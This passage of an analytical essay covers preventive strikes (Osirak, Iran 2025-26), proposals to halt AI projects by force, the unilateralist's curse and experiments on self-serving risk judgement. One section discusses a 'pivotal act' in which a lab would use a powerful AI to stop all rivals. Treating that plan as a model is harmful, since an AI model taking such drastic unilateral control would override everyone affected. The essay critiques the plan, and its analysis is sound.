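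Buying time can also be worth less than it appears. Braut-Hegghammer asks in her policy brief, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of getting a bomb in the next five years and, if it fails, a 15% chance in the ten years after that. Its overall chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%. A strike might cut the first figure to 2% but make the rival so determined that the second rises to 40%. The overall chance would then be 41.2%, although the strike would look like a success for five years. To lower the overall chance, the attacker would have to use those years to bring the later chance below about 22%, perhaps by negotiating or getting inspectors back in.

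She suggests that the answer depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, but one that already knows how to make bomb material can recover faster and has a new reason to finish. In 2011, she gave Iran as an example of the second kind.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel said it had to act before it lost its last opportunity and that Iran was already at war with it, while the United States told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence. Iran called the strikes aggression against sites under international inspection. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. A second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout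 of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports Iran's argument that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replies that inspection is a legal obligation, and in September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. In Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026), Iran's ambassador complains of a double standard that protects the aggressor.

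President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. But that August, according to INSS's *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point* (2025), the Israeli prime minister confirmed that Iran still had 400 kg of enriched uranium and said Israel had known in advance that the strikes would not destroy it. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes. By mid-November 2026, the only site they had seen that autumn was the Bushehr power plant, and they could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was or whether Iran still had the 440.9 kg they had estimated in June 2025. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any of it, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes, and Grossi has seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But the strikes have strengthened calls within Iran to reconsider its policy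 of stopping short of a weapon, according to Zimmt's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from attack. Iran's leaders could take that as a reason to give up the programme or to finish the bomb, and outsiders cannot yet tell which they will choose.

### Proposals to stop AI projects by force

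Some people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone have reasoned about rival AI projects much as Israel reasoned about Osirak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that it would not be enough for one careful group to build a powerful AI safely, because a careless group would soon build another. The careful group would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying the world's specialised AI chips, though he said he would not actually choose this act.

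Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had already objected to such plans in a 2022 essay on pivotal act intentions. If a laboratory means to force all the others to stop, the others have good reason to fear it. They may hurry or hide their work, and they will be less willing to cooperate on safety. Critch thought it better to persuade governments and other institutions to regulate AI, so that no single group has to take control. Saddam expanded his nuclear programme after Israel bombed his reactor, but on Critch's argument a plan can provoke rivals as soon as they suspect it. A group that plans a pivotal act because it thinks joint restraint is unlikely may therefore make restraint even less likely. Yudkowsky doubts that governments would act competently or in time, and he may be right.

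In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he proposed a different plan, an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that states should track the sale of AI chips and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement and even at some risk of nuclear war. When critics accused him of inciting violence, he answered that he was asking states to enforce a ban and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and useless.

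Accepting a risk of nuclear war makes sense only if the forbidden training run is very likely to cause something worse. Someone who thinks the run would almost certainly kill everyone will think a 2% risk of nuclear war is worth taking to stop it. But if they put the chance of extinction from that run at 1%, they will think striking the data centre is more dangerous than allowing the run, unless they consider nuclear war much less bad than extinction. Either way, the risk would fall on billions of people, most of whom have never heard either estimate.

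Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would know this, none would try to dominate. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described relations between the great powers.

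Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas under this proposal states would attack because of a rival's research progress, which is hard to observe. If one large project in fifty were a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognised 90% of the real bids but also raised the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects, about 84% of their alarms would be false. Rivals could also disperse and hide their computers, as states did with their nuclear sites after Osirak. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that threats can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger them. That is true of cautious governments, but even a threat that usually deters will sometimes fail, and the state that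 made it must then carry it out or abandon it.

### Force under a treaty

Enforcing an agreed ban, unlike striking alone, meets much of the Spanish delegate's objection. A state that signs a treaty accepts the rules before anyone accuses it of a violation, and the same rules bind the states that enforce them. Inspectors or a council can hear the accused state's response before deciding whether it broke the rules. An airstrike would still endanger people who live near a data centre, but their government would have had a say in the rules.

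Yudkowsky's proposal has these advantages only in part. A treaty generally binds only the states that have joined it, so an attack on a country outside the agreement would still need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. Under the deterrence proposal, each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

Collective enforcement worked in Iraq after 1991, when inspectors acting for the Security Council found and dismantled the secret nuclear programme that Iraq had built after the Osirak raid. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council's permanent members agreed on what to do. They are divided over Iran, and China and Russia are likely to veto any new sanctions. A state that strikes after the Council has failed to act has at least shown others its evidence and let the accused state reply, so it has a better claim than one that never went to the Council.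 But it is still judging its own case, and must show that the danger required immediate action.

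## A model of well-meaning actors who can each act alone

Israel and Iraq had different goals, but people who share a goal and judge honestly can still do harm if any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon many people know about it.

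All the scientists want to protect the public. Each has to estimate whether publishing the secret would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains some error. Any one of them can publish it, so the scientist with the most favourable estimate in effect decides for everyone. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the act therefore happens more often than it should. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

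### The chance that someone acts

Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each of n scientists has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. Each then holds back with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance when p is 10%.

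| Scientists who could publish | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Nobody becomes more reckless as the group grows. Each scientist is still right nine times out of ten.

In the paper, p depends on how bad the act is. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. People misjudge a much worse act less often. At a true value of −3, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is less than 1% with five actors, but about 13% with a hundred. A dangerous technology is therefore a bigger problem once it becomes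 cheap enough for a hundred groups to use, even if all of them are careful.

A group in which anyone can act is poor at stopping bad ideas, and errors towards caution do not balance this out, because the group misses a good idea only if everyone holds back. If the true value is +1, each of the five actors has the same 16% chance of wrongly holding back, but all five would do so only about once in ten thousand cases.

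### Why the one who acts has probably made the largest error

Economists found the same pattern in auctions and call it the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field, each has to guess how much oil the field holds. The highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated most, so it tends to pay too much even if the guesses are accurate on average. Although the scientists want to protect the public rather than make a profit, the most optimistic estimate decides what happens in both cases.

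For the earlier act with a true value of −1, the average of five estimates will usually be close to −1, but the highest of the five will on average be about +0.16, and the highest of ten about +0.54. Anyone who goes ahead is therefore not typical of the group and must have overestimated the act's value by at least 1.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if a group's members make independent errors and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five scientists who are each wrong 10% of the time would vote to publish the harmful discovery just under 1% of the time, compared with 41% if any of them can publish alone.

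Real examples are harder to find than we would expect from the arithmetic. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits but didn't, though perhaps most of them never thought of it. Someone's failure to act is evidence against the act only if they considered it and decided not to.

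Bostrom and his co-authors also mention Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and the paper says this "unilaterally triggered" the British project. That seems to give him too much credit, since Frisch and Peierls made their own case for a bomb. But the example shows that one person's silence can achieve little when others are having the same idea.

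### When one actor can block something good

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite of the scientists' problem, because the actor with the most pessimistic estimate can block a good act. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he is not released. If five actors are each wrong 10% of the time, at least one of them will block a good act 41% of the time.

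The paper gives vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, though it notes that many reflect national interests. A rule that lets any state stop an act avoids the first problem but creates the second. Joint restraint between rivals is exposed to both problems, because an actor that wrongly decides to go ahead also destroys the agreement restraining the others.

### Talking, adjusting and deferring

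Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who can each act or block alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

The first remedy is to share evidence and reasoning. If five actors go ahead only when the average of their estimates is positive, an act with a true value of −1 will happen about 1.3% of the time instead of 58%. But the actors have to know about one another, have time to talk and be able to share what they know safely. The HIV scientists could do this among themselves, but they could not consult other laboratories without revealing the secret they were arguing about. People may also still disagree after discussion.

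The second remedy works without any communication. A scientist who wants to publish can reason that her choice matters only if all the others hold back, because otherwise someone else will publish anyway. She should therefore ask what she would believe if they all held back. Suppose that before looking at the evidence she thinks publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and that each of the five scientists judges correctly 90% of the time. Her own judgment makes it 90% likely that publishing is good. But if the other four have each independently decided against it, the odds are 729 to 1 that she is wrong.

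Actors can apply this by requiring a higher estimate of an act's value before they go ahead. In one version of the model, where possible acts have an average value of zero and the estimates are quite noisy, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two possible actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. To set the right threshold, actors need some idea of how many others could act and how reliable everyone's estimates are. The paper expresses doubt that people can usually work this out.

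There is a further complication, which the forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* explains. If every scientist reasons in this way and stays silent, then the others' silence no longer says anything about what they think. Each could then trust her own judgment again and publish, which brings back the original problem. One stable solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only with a certain probability. The essay considers fifteen scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and both mistakes are equally costly, the results are these:

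| Rule | A harmful discovery gets out | A useful discovery stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each who is in favour publishes with a probability of about 15% | 43% | 18% |
| The majority decides | 2% | 2% |

If the scientists adjust, the chance that a harmful discovery gets out no longer approaches certainty as the group grows. Even with a thousand scientists, it would be only about 42%. But that is still a poor result, since a vote would almost never lead to the wrong decision.

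The third remedy is for actors to defer to the group in what they do, even if they still disagree. Even an absurd rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five scientists decide, would cut the chance of publishing a harmful discovery from 41% to 10%. More sensibly, actors can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing.

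Voting requires a decision about who votes. Bostrom and his co-authors mostly consider votes among those who could carry out the act, but they note that this may exclude millions of people whom the act would affect. They also note that it may exclude people who cannot carry out the act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, if only countries with nuclear weapons voted on whether such weapons made the world safer, the result would not be very informative.

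### How people behave in experiments

In an auction experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, buyers bid for items whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepted any bid that was high enough, so a buyer whose bid was accepted could infer that the item was probably one of the less valuable ones. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the average bids with those of a buyer who takes this inference into account. In one version, buyers bid 3.78 when the best bid was about 3.00. In another, they bid 0.74 when the best bid was about 1.00, because they overlooked that a higher bid would also win better items. In a third, where the inference did not change the best bid, they bid 2.03 when the best bid was 2.00. Buyers seem to have had trouble with this inference rather than with bidding in general.

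In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges read about situations in which one decision could impose an event on everyone. In others, members of the public played games for money. Participants often imposed an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though other people might know more.

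In one game in Baldava's computer simulation *Unilateralist*, a reward is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. Each player privately receives a hint about which box it is in and learns how reliable the hint is, from 51% to 100%. The group opens Box A unless at least one player chooses B. To do as well as possible, players in a group of three should choose B only if a hint pointing to B is at least about 74% reliable. In a group of forty, the hint should be at least 96% reliable.

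In Baldava's rough approximation of the players' behaviour, when the reward is one cent, the threshold for acting on a hint is about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of forty. That is about right for the small group but far too low for the large one. If all forty players used 77%, they would open the wrong box 89% of the time when the reward was in Box A, compared with about 6% at the correct threshold. These figures come from a third party's simulation, but they fit the conclusion that people do not become cautious enough as the group grows.

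Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result and sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable, which works against the curse. This reluctance made people impose less often when only a few could act and they knew that the stakes were high. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* suggests a reason for it. People who decided for others felt less confident, however well they were doing, and this was the main cause of their reluctance.

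This is mildly reassuring about a handful of governments facing a great danger. But a government that makes a necessity claim also expects blame if it stays out and disaster follows, so fear of responsibility may push it towards acting as well as away from it. It will also have had little practice, because nobody can practise on disasters that have never happened. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which companies bidding in American federal auctions avoided the winner's curse impressively well, but companies can bid many times and lose money when they get it wrong.

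### When actors share the same information

The formula assumes independent errors, but people often read the same reports and trust the same experts. Suppose five governments all rely on one intelligence report that has a 10% chance of making a harmful act look good. They will all be right or all be wrong, so the chance that someone acts is 10%, the same as for one government. Voting wouldn't lower that chance, because they would all vote the same way.

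Shared information also changes what a dissenter should think. Suppose four governments rely on one report, while the fifth has a separate source that is equally reliable. Only the fifth favours acting. It is outnumbered four to one, but there are only two pieces of evidence, and they point in opposite directions. If the act was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the odds are still even, rather than 729 to 1. A reader commenting on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about a majority who all take their opinions from the same guru.

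An actor who wants to go ahead against the majority therefore needs to find out how the others reached their view. If they examined the question separately, their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. The actor should also ask where its own opinion came from, because having information the others lack is a much better reason to dissent than feeling confident.

### When it matters who acts

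The model assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out. Many people who make necessity claims deny this. They say that the dangerous project will be less dangerous in their hands than in a rival's, not that it is good in itself. If a rival is going to build the weapon whatever anyone else does, the scientists' problem no longer applies, because holding back would not stop the weapon from being built.

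Actors can also misjudge themselves. Suppose ten groups each consider joining a race because they might be safer than the groups already in it, but none would actually make the race safer. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would, there is a 65% chance that at least one will join. A group about to join should therefore ask why others that were equally careful and well informed stayed out. It may have better safety methods than they do, or it may have overestimated its own.

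This calculation still assumes that every group means well. Bias from self-interest would usually make p larger. The free-driver problem, in which whoever wants the most of something imposes it on everyone else, can arise even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Institutions that already deal with the problem

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepted the paper's result but questioned how often it matters. His *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. Competitors have probably seen the same molecule, but the researcher should still pass it on because later tests exist to find side effects. Similarly, a market can benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even if most of those ideas fail.

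In these examples, a later stage catches the error before it does much harm. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there is no such safeguard, such as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. In the 1920s governments were not equipped to control pollution, so nobody stopped manufacturers from putting lead in petrol. More recently, researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, which Armstrong thinks were never designed for a risk of that size. An actor who takes an unprecedented risk to prevent an unprecedented disaster may face all three conditions, and has little reason to assume that someone else will catch its mistakes.

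### Whether acting alone has usually turned out well

A more serious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their contemporaries. Bostrom and his co-authors admit this and say it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have made things better. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, even calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

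They suggest several explanations. People may remember the successes better than the failures, past societies may have punished independence so harshly that some extra willingness to act alone was useful, or humanity may have been lucky. The earlier version points out that many gambles on science were parts of one large bet that new knowledge would turn out well, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks.

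These explanations lead to different advice. If we have been lucky so far, people should follow the principle now. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, removing the curse would help only where people no longer defer too much. Bostrom and his co-authors think this deference has weakened in science, which now rewards originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the pressure to conform is permanent, and that another rule in favour of conformity would slow progress in most fields. It accepts special caution about weapons technology, but treats well-meaning individuals as only a minor part of that danger.

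The essay's examples of good unilateral acts include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Neither was disagreeing with well-meaning colleagues about how to reach a shared goal, so these cases do not refute the model. But they show how badly a principle of conformity could go wrong if people applied it to any group they belonged to.

Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Most others with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. That seems right, since secrecy had left out the people being sent to fight. But this also makes the principle less definite, because a determined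 actor can usually imagine a group that would agree with him. The earlier version of the paper adds that better cooperation is not always good for everyone else, as when mafia bosses run a cartel.

### Barry Marshall's experiment on himself

Barry Marshall was also right when most of his profession disagreed with him. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and many doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach. Marshall, a young doctor in Perth, Australia, and the pathologist Robin Warren kept finding the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients with inflamed stomachs. Marshall tried and failed to infect piglets with it. In 1984, after an examination showed that his stomach was healthy, he drank a culture of the bacteria. Within days he was vomiting, and a second examination found inflammation and the bacterium. He did not develop an ulcer, so the experiment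 proved less than people sometimes claim. Later trials showed that killing the bacteria stopped most ulcers from coming back, and he and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Marshall did not ask his hospital's ethics committee for permission, but he would have been the main person to suffer if he had been wrong about the risk. His family also ran a small risk, because the bacterium can pass between people who live together, and he had not told his wife. A doctor who secretly gave the same culture to patients would have been just as right about the bacterium, on the same evidence, but would have seriously wronged them.

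His colleagues' doubts gave Marshall reason to be less sure of himself, but not to stop looking for evidence. His experiment gave them a result they could check before anyone treated patients differently. People who want to prevent a worldwide disaster can rarely test their plan on themselves first.

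## Experiments on self-serving judgments of risk

The unilateralist's curse assumes that people misjudge at random. But people who stand to gain from going ahead are more likely to err in favor of it, often through motivated reasoning that they do not notice. Clifford's shipowner is a fictional example. Economists and psychologists have looked for real cases in experiments, randomly assigning who gains from which conclusion. If people assigned different interests then believe different things, those interests are very probably the cause, rather than some earlier difference between the people.

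### Two sides of one lawsuit

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments in which pairs of participants negotiated a lawsuit. One participant played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for accuracy. They had thirty minutes to agree on a settlement, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award, which was $30,560.

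Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the more likely they were to need the judge to decide, although the delay cost them both money. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had already found a similar pattern in simulated wage talks, where pairs with more biased ideas of a fair wage had longer strikes.

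Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when people learned which side they were on. Some of the 94 participants learned it before reading the case file and others only afterwards. All of them had the same interest in winning by the time they guessed the judge's award. But the guesses of those who had known their side while reading were about one standard deviation further apart, and they settled less often. They seem to have become biased while taking in the evidence, so resolving to be fair afterwards would not have helped them much.

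Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory and found a bias in the same direction, but about half as large. For settlements, their statistical comparison favoured no effect over the original finding. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. The bias is probably real, since other studies find it too, but the first estimates of its size were too high.

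Experienced people can also show a self-serving bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that found it in wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, report that earlier research found the same tendency in lawyers and law students acting for a client.

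Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected the other side to be biased, but not themselves. Making them argue against their own side did help. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among pairs who made no list, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 above the defendant's, and nine of 26 pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who made one, the difference was $4,676, and one of 23 failed to settle. The instructions also mentioned that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect, so this information, rather than the list, may have changed some students' guesses. The sample was also small. Still, writing a list of objections takes little effort, and psychologists have found that the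 same method reduces several other biases.

### Debaters who came to believe their assigned side

Debating competitions assign people to a side at random, and the debaters care about winning. For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Before each debate, the organisers announced a motion, for example that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The debaters learned their side and had fifteen minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chance of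 a cash prize.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, each side thought the factual claims that suited it were more likely to be true than the other side did, by 7 percentage points. The groups also differed by 6 points on whether the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on it. Because this question excluded their own debate, confidence in their own skill could not explain the difference. A third measure, how they divided money between charities, showed little effect at this stage.

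The debaters then heard the other side's case for an hour. Afterwards, the gap on the facts was 5 points and the gap on who would win was 8, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters could list more arguments for their opponents' side than before, so they had been listening. At the two competitions where the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, most of the effect remained.

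Debaters with more experience showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about who would win. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The adjudicators, themselves experienced debaters, predicted the bias quite well, so the bias persists even though people in the debating world know about it.

These effects are about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compared them with, and they varied a lot from one motion to another. A 7-point difference can still matter, because many necessity claims depend on smaller ones. Suppose that going ahead and staying out each carry an 18% chance of disaster. An actor who shades each figure by 3.5 points in its own favour will put the risk at 14.5% for going ahead and 21.5% for staying out. It will sincerely believe that its plan prevents about a third of the danger,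 even though the plan doesn't reduce the danger at all.

One possible reason for the bias is that sincere people are more persuasive. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), by two of the same researchers, describes an earlier laboratory study in which people became more confident that they had done well on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others of it. The researchers also raised some people's confidence directly, and those people were then more convincing. Someone who has to win over investors, voters or a cabinet may therefore come to believe in a plan partly because the job requires them to argue for it.

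### A small risk as a reason to keep the money

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tested whether people treat the same risk differently when it gives them a reason to be selfish. She asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to make a series of choices involving money for themselves and money for the American Red Cross. She first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, which might be $20 for one student. She then made the donation risky, so that the Red Cross might get either the $20 or nothing.

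When students chose between a risky donation to the Red Cross and a smaller but certain one, they had nothing to gain either way. A 5% risk that the charity would get nothing reduced the value they put on the donation by 8%, close to what the odds justify. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same risk reduced that value by 32%. The student in the example would have valued a 95% chance of $20 for the Red Cross the same as a certain donation of $18.40, but would have given up that chance for anything over $6.80 in cash.

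Students also became more lenient about risk in their own gambles when their interests competed with the charity's. Without that conflict, they cut the value of both the charity's gamble and their own by about half for a 50% risk. With it, they cut the charity's by 60% and their own by 40%. In a separate task, the students who showed this bias were also more likely to avoid finding out how their choices affected others, which suggests that some people use excuses more readily than others.

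When other researchers repeated the study, participants again gave too much weight to the charity's risk, though the effect was smaller, and they did not give too little to their own. If that pattern holds for necessity claims, an actor is more likely to exaggerate the chance that the alternative will fail than to overlook the dangers of its own plan. Joint restraint can fail, just as the donation could, but an honest actor weighs that chance as it would if it had nothing to gain from dismissing restraint.

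### Choosing not to know

The separate task in Exley's study came from an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. In the basic version, participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters gave up a dollar so that the stranger got four more.

In the second version, participants knew that the first option paid them $6 and the second $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was best for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. A little under half never clicked it, and most of those took the $6. When the amounts had not been swapped, only a little over a third of participants now chose the equal split.

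Someone who cared about the stranger would have clicked, and someone who cared only about money had no reason to avoid it. Many people seem to have wanted the extra dollar without knowing that they had taken it at someone else's expense. Only a few dozen people made the choice in the original experiment, but the result has held up. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled data from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided free information about how their choices affected others.

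Like a participant who doesn't click the button, the shipowner avoided information he could have had, since he could have paid for a survey of the hull. An actor that commissions detailed work on how dangerous its rivals are, but none on whether they would accept a limit, does the same. It may later say truthfully that it had no evidence that restraint was possible.

### When "someone else will do it" is a good argument

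The replacement argument is that your act makes no difference because someone else would do the same. Arms dealers have long used it, and AI companies now use a version of it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but he says someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

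Glover separates this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each leaves someone hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers lose just as much, but no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice. Glover thinks it absurd to call the second kind of theft innocent, and argues that each bandit must count his share of the total loss.

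This doesn't answer the scientist, who says the total harm will be the same whatever he does. Whether he is right depends on how likely someone is to replace him and how much harm the replacement would do.

| What happens if he refuses | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the job | 0 |
| There is an 80% chance that someone equally good takes it | 8 |
| Someone equally good is certain to take it | 10 |
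| There is an 80% chance that someone takes it whose work leads to 15 deaths | 12 |

If only the number of deaths matters, the argument succeeds in the last two rows. His refusal saves nobody in the third row and leads to two more deaths in the fourth, which represents the rival premise. The argument fails in the second row, probably the most common case, because even if someone else will probably do the work, he could still prevent two deaths by refusing. The laboratory also presumably offered him the job because it thought he was better than the next candidate. If so, refusing would delay the work or make it less effective.

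Even when the calculations are correct, the argument leaves several things out. It treats other people's choices as fixed. If ten chemists could do the work and each accepts it because the other nine would, each is right about the others, but together they staff the laboratory. If they could agree to refuse, there would be no weapon. A respected scientist who takes the job also makes it easier for the next one to follow.

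Many people also think that it matters who does the harm, even when the total is the same. A hired killer may know that if he refuses a contract, another killer will carry it out the next day. If he accepts, the victim loses only a day of life, so on a strict view that only outcomes count, he has done little harm. Few people would call what he did trivial, which is a reason to doubt the view unless its surprising conclusion is true. The fact that another killer would take the contract shows at most that refusing would not help the victim, and helping the victim is only one of several reasons to refuse.

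### Testing the argument on mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, tests whether people are more willing to agree to harm when others may cause it anyway. Participants could receive money if they agreed to the killing of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved some of them. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, people decided in groups of eight without knowing what the rest had chosen. If even one person agreed, all eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in groups. A second experiment, with donations to charity in place of mice, gave the same result, and the effect grew when people repeated the task.

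Some of this may be sound reasoning. Suppose that each of the other seven has a 40% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all refuse is 0.6^7, or about 3%, so refusing saves eight mice 3% of the time, an average of 0.22 mice. Someone deciding alone would have saved one mouse for certain by refusing. But if each of the others has only a 20% chance of agreeing, they will all refuse about 21% of the time, and one more refusal saves an average of 1.7 mice, more than it would alone. Refusing saves the same average number of mice in the group as alone when each other person has about a 26% chance of agreeing.

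A participant who wants the money has a reason to believe that at least one of the other seven will agree to kill the mice. Falk and his colleagues asked participants how likely they thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome, and these beliefs largely explained the difference between the two conditions. This doesn't show that the beliefs were biased, since a low estimate was often correct. But a group can kill the mice even if nobody in it prefers to, because one of the eight may agree only because they expect someone else to.

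In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied when people rely on the argument that if they don't do something, someone else will. Participants in their experiments could take a selfish action, knowing that someone else could take it if they declined. This knowledge made participants more likely to act selfishly when no social norm marked the action as immoral, but it made no difference when such a norm existed.

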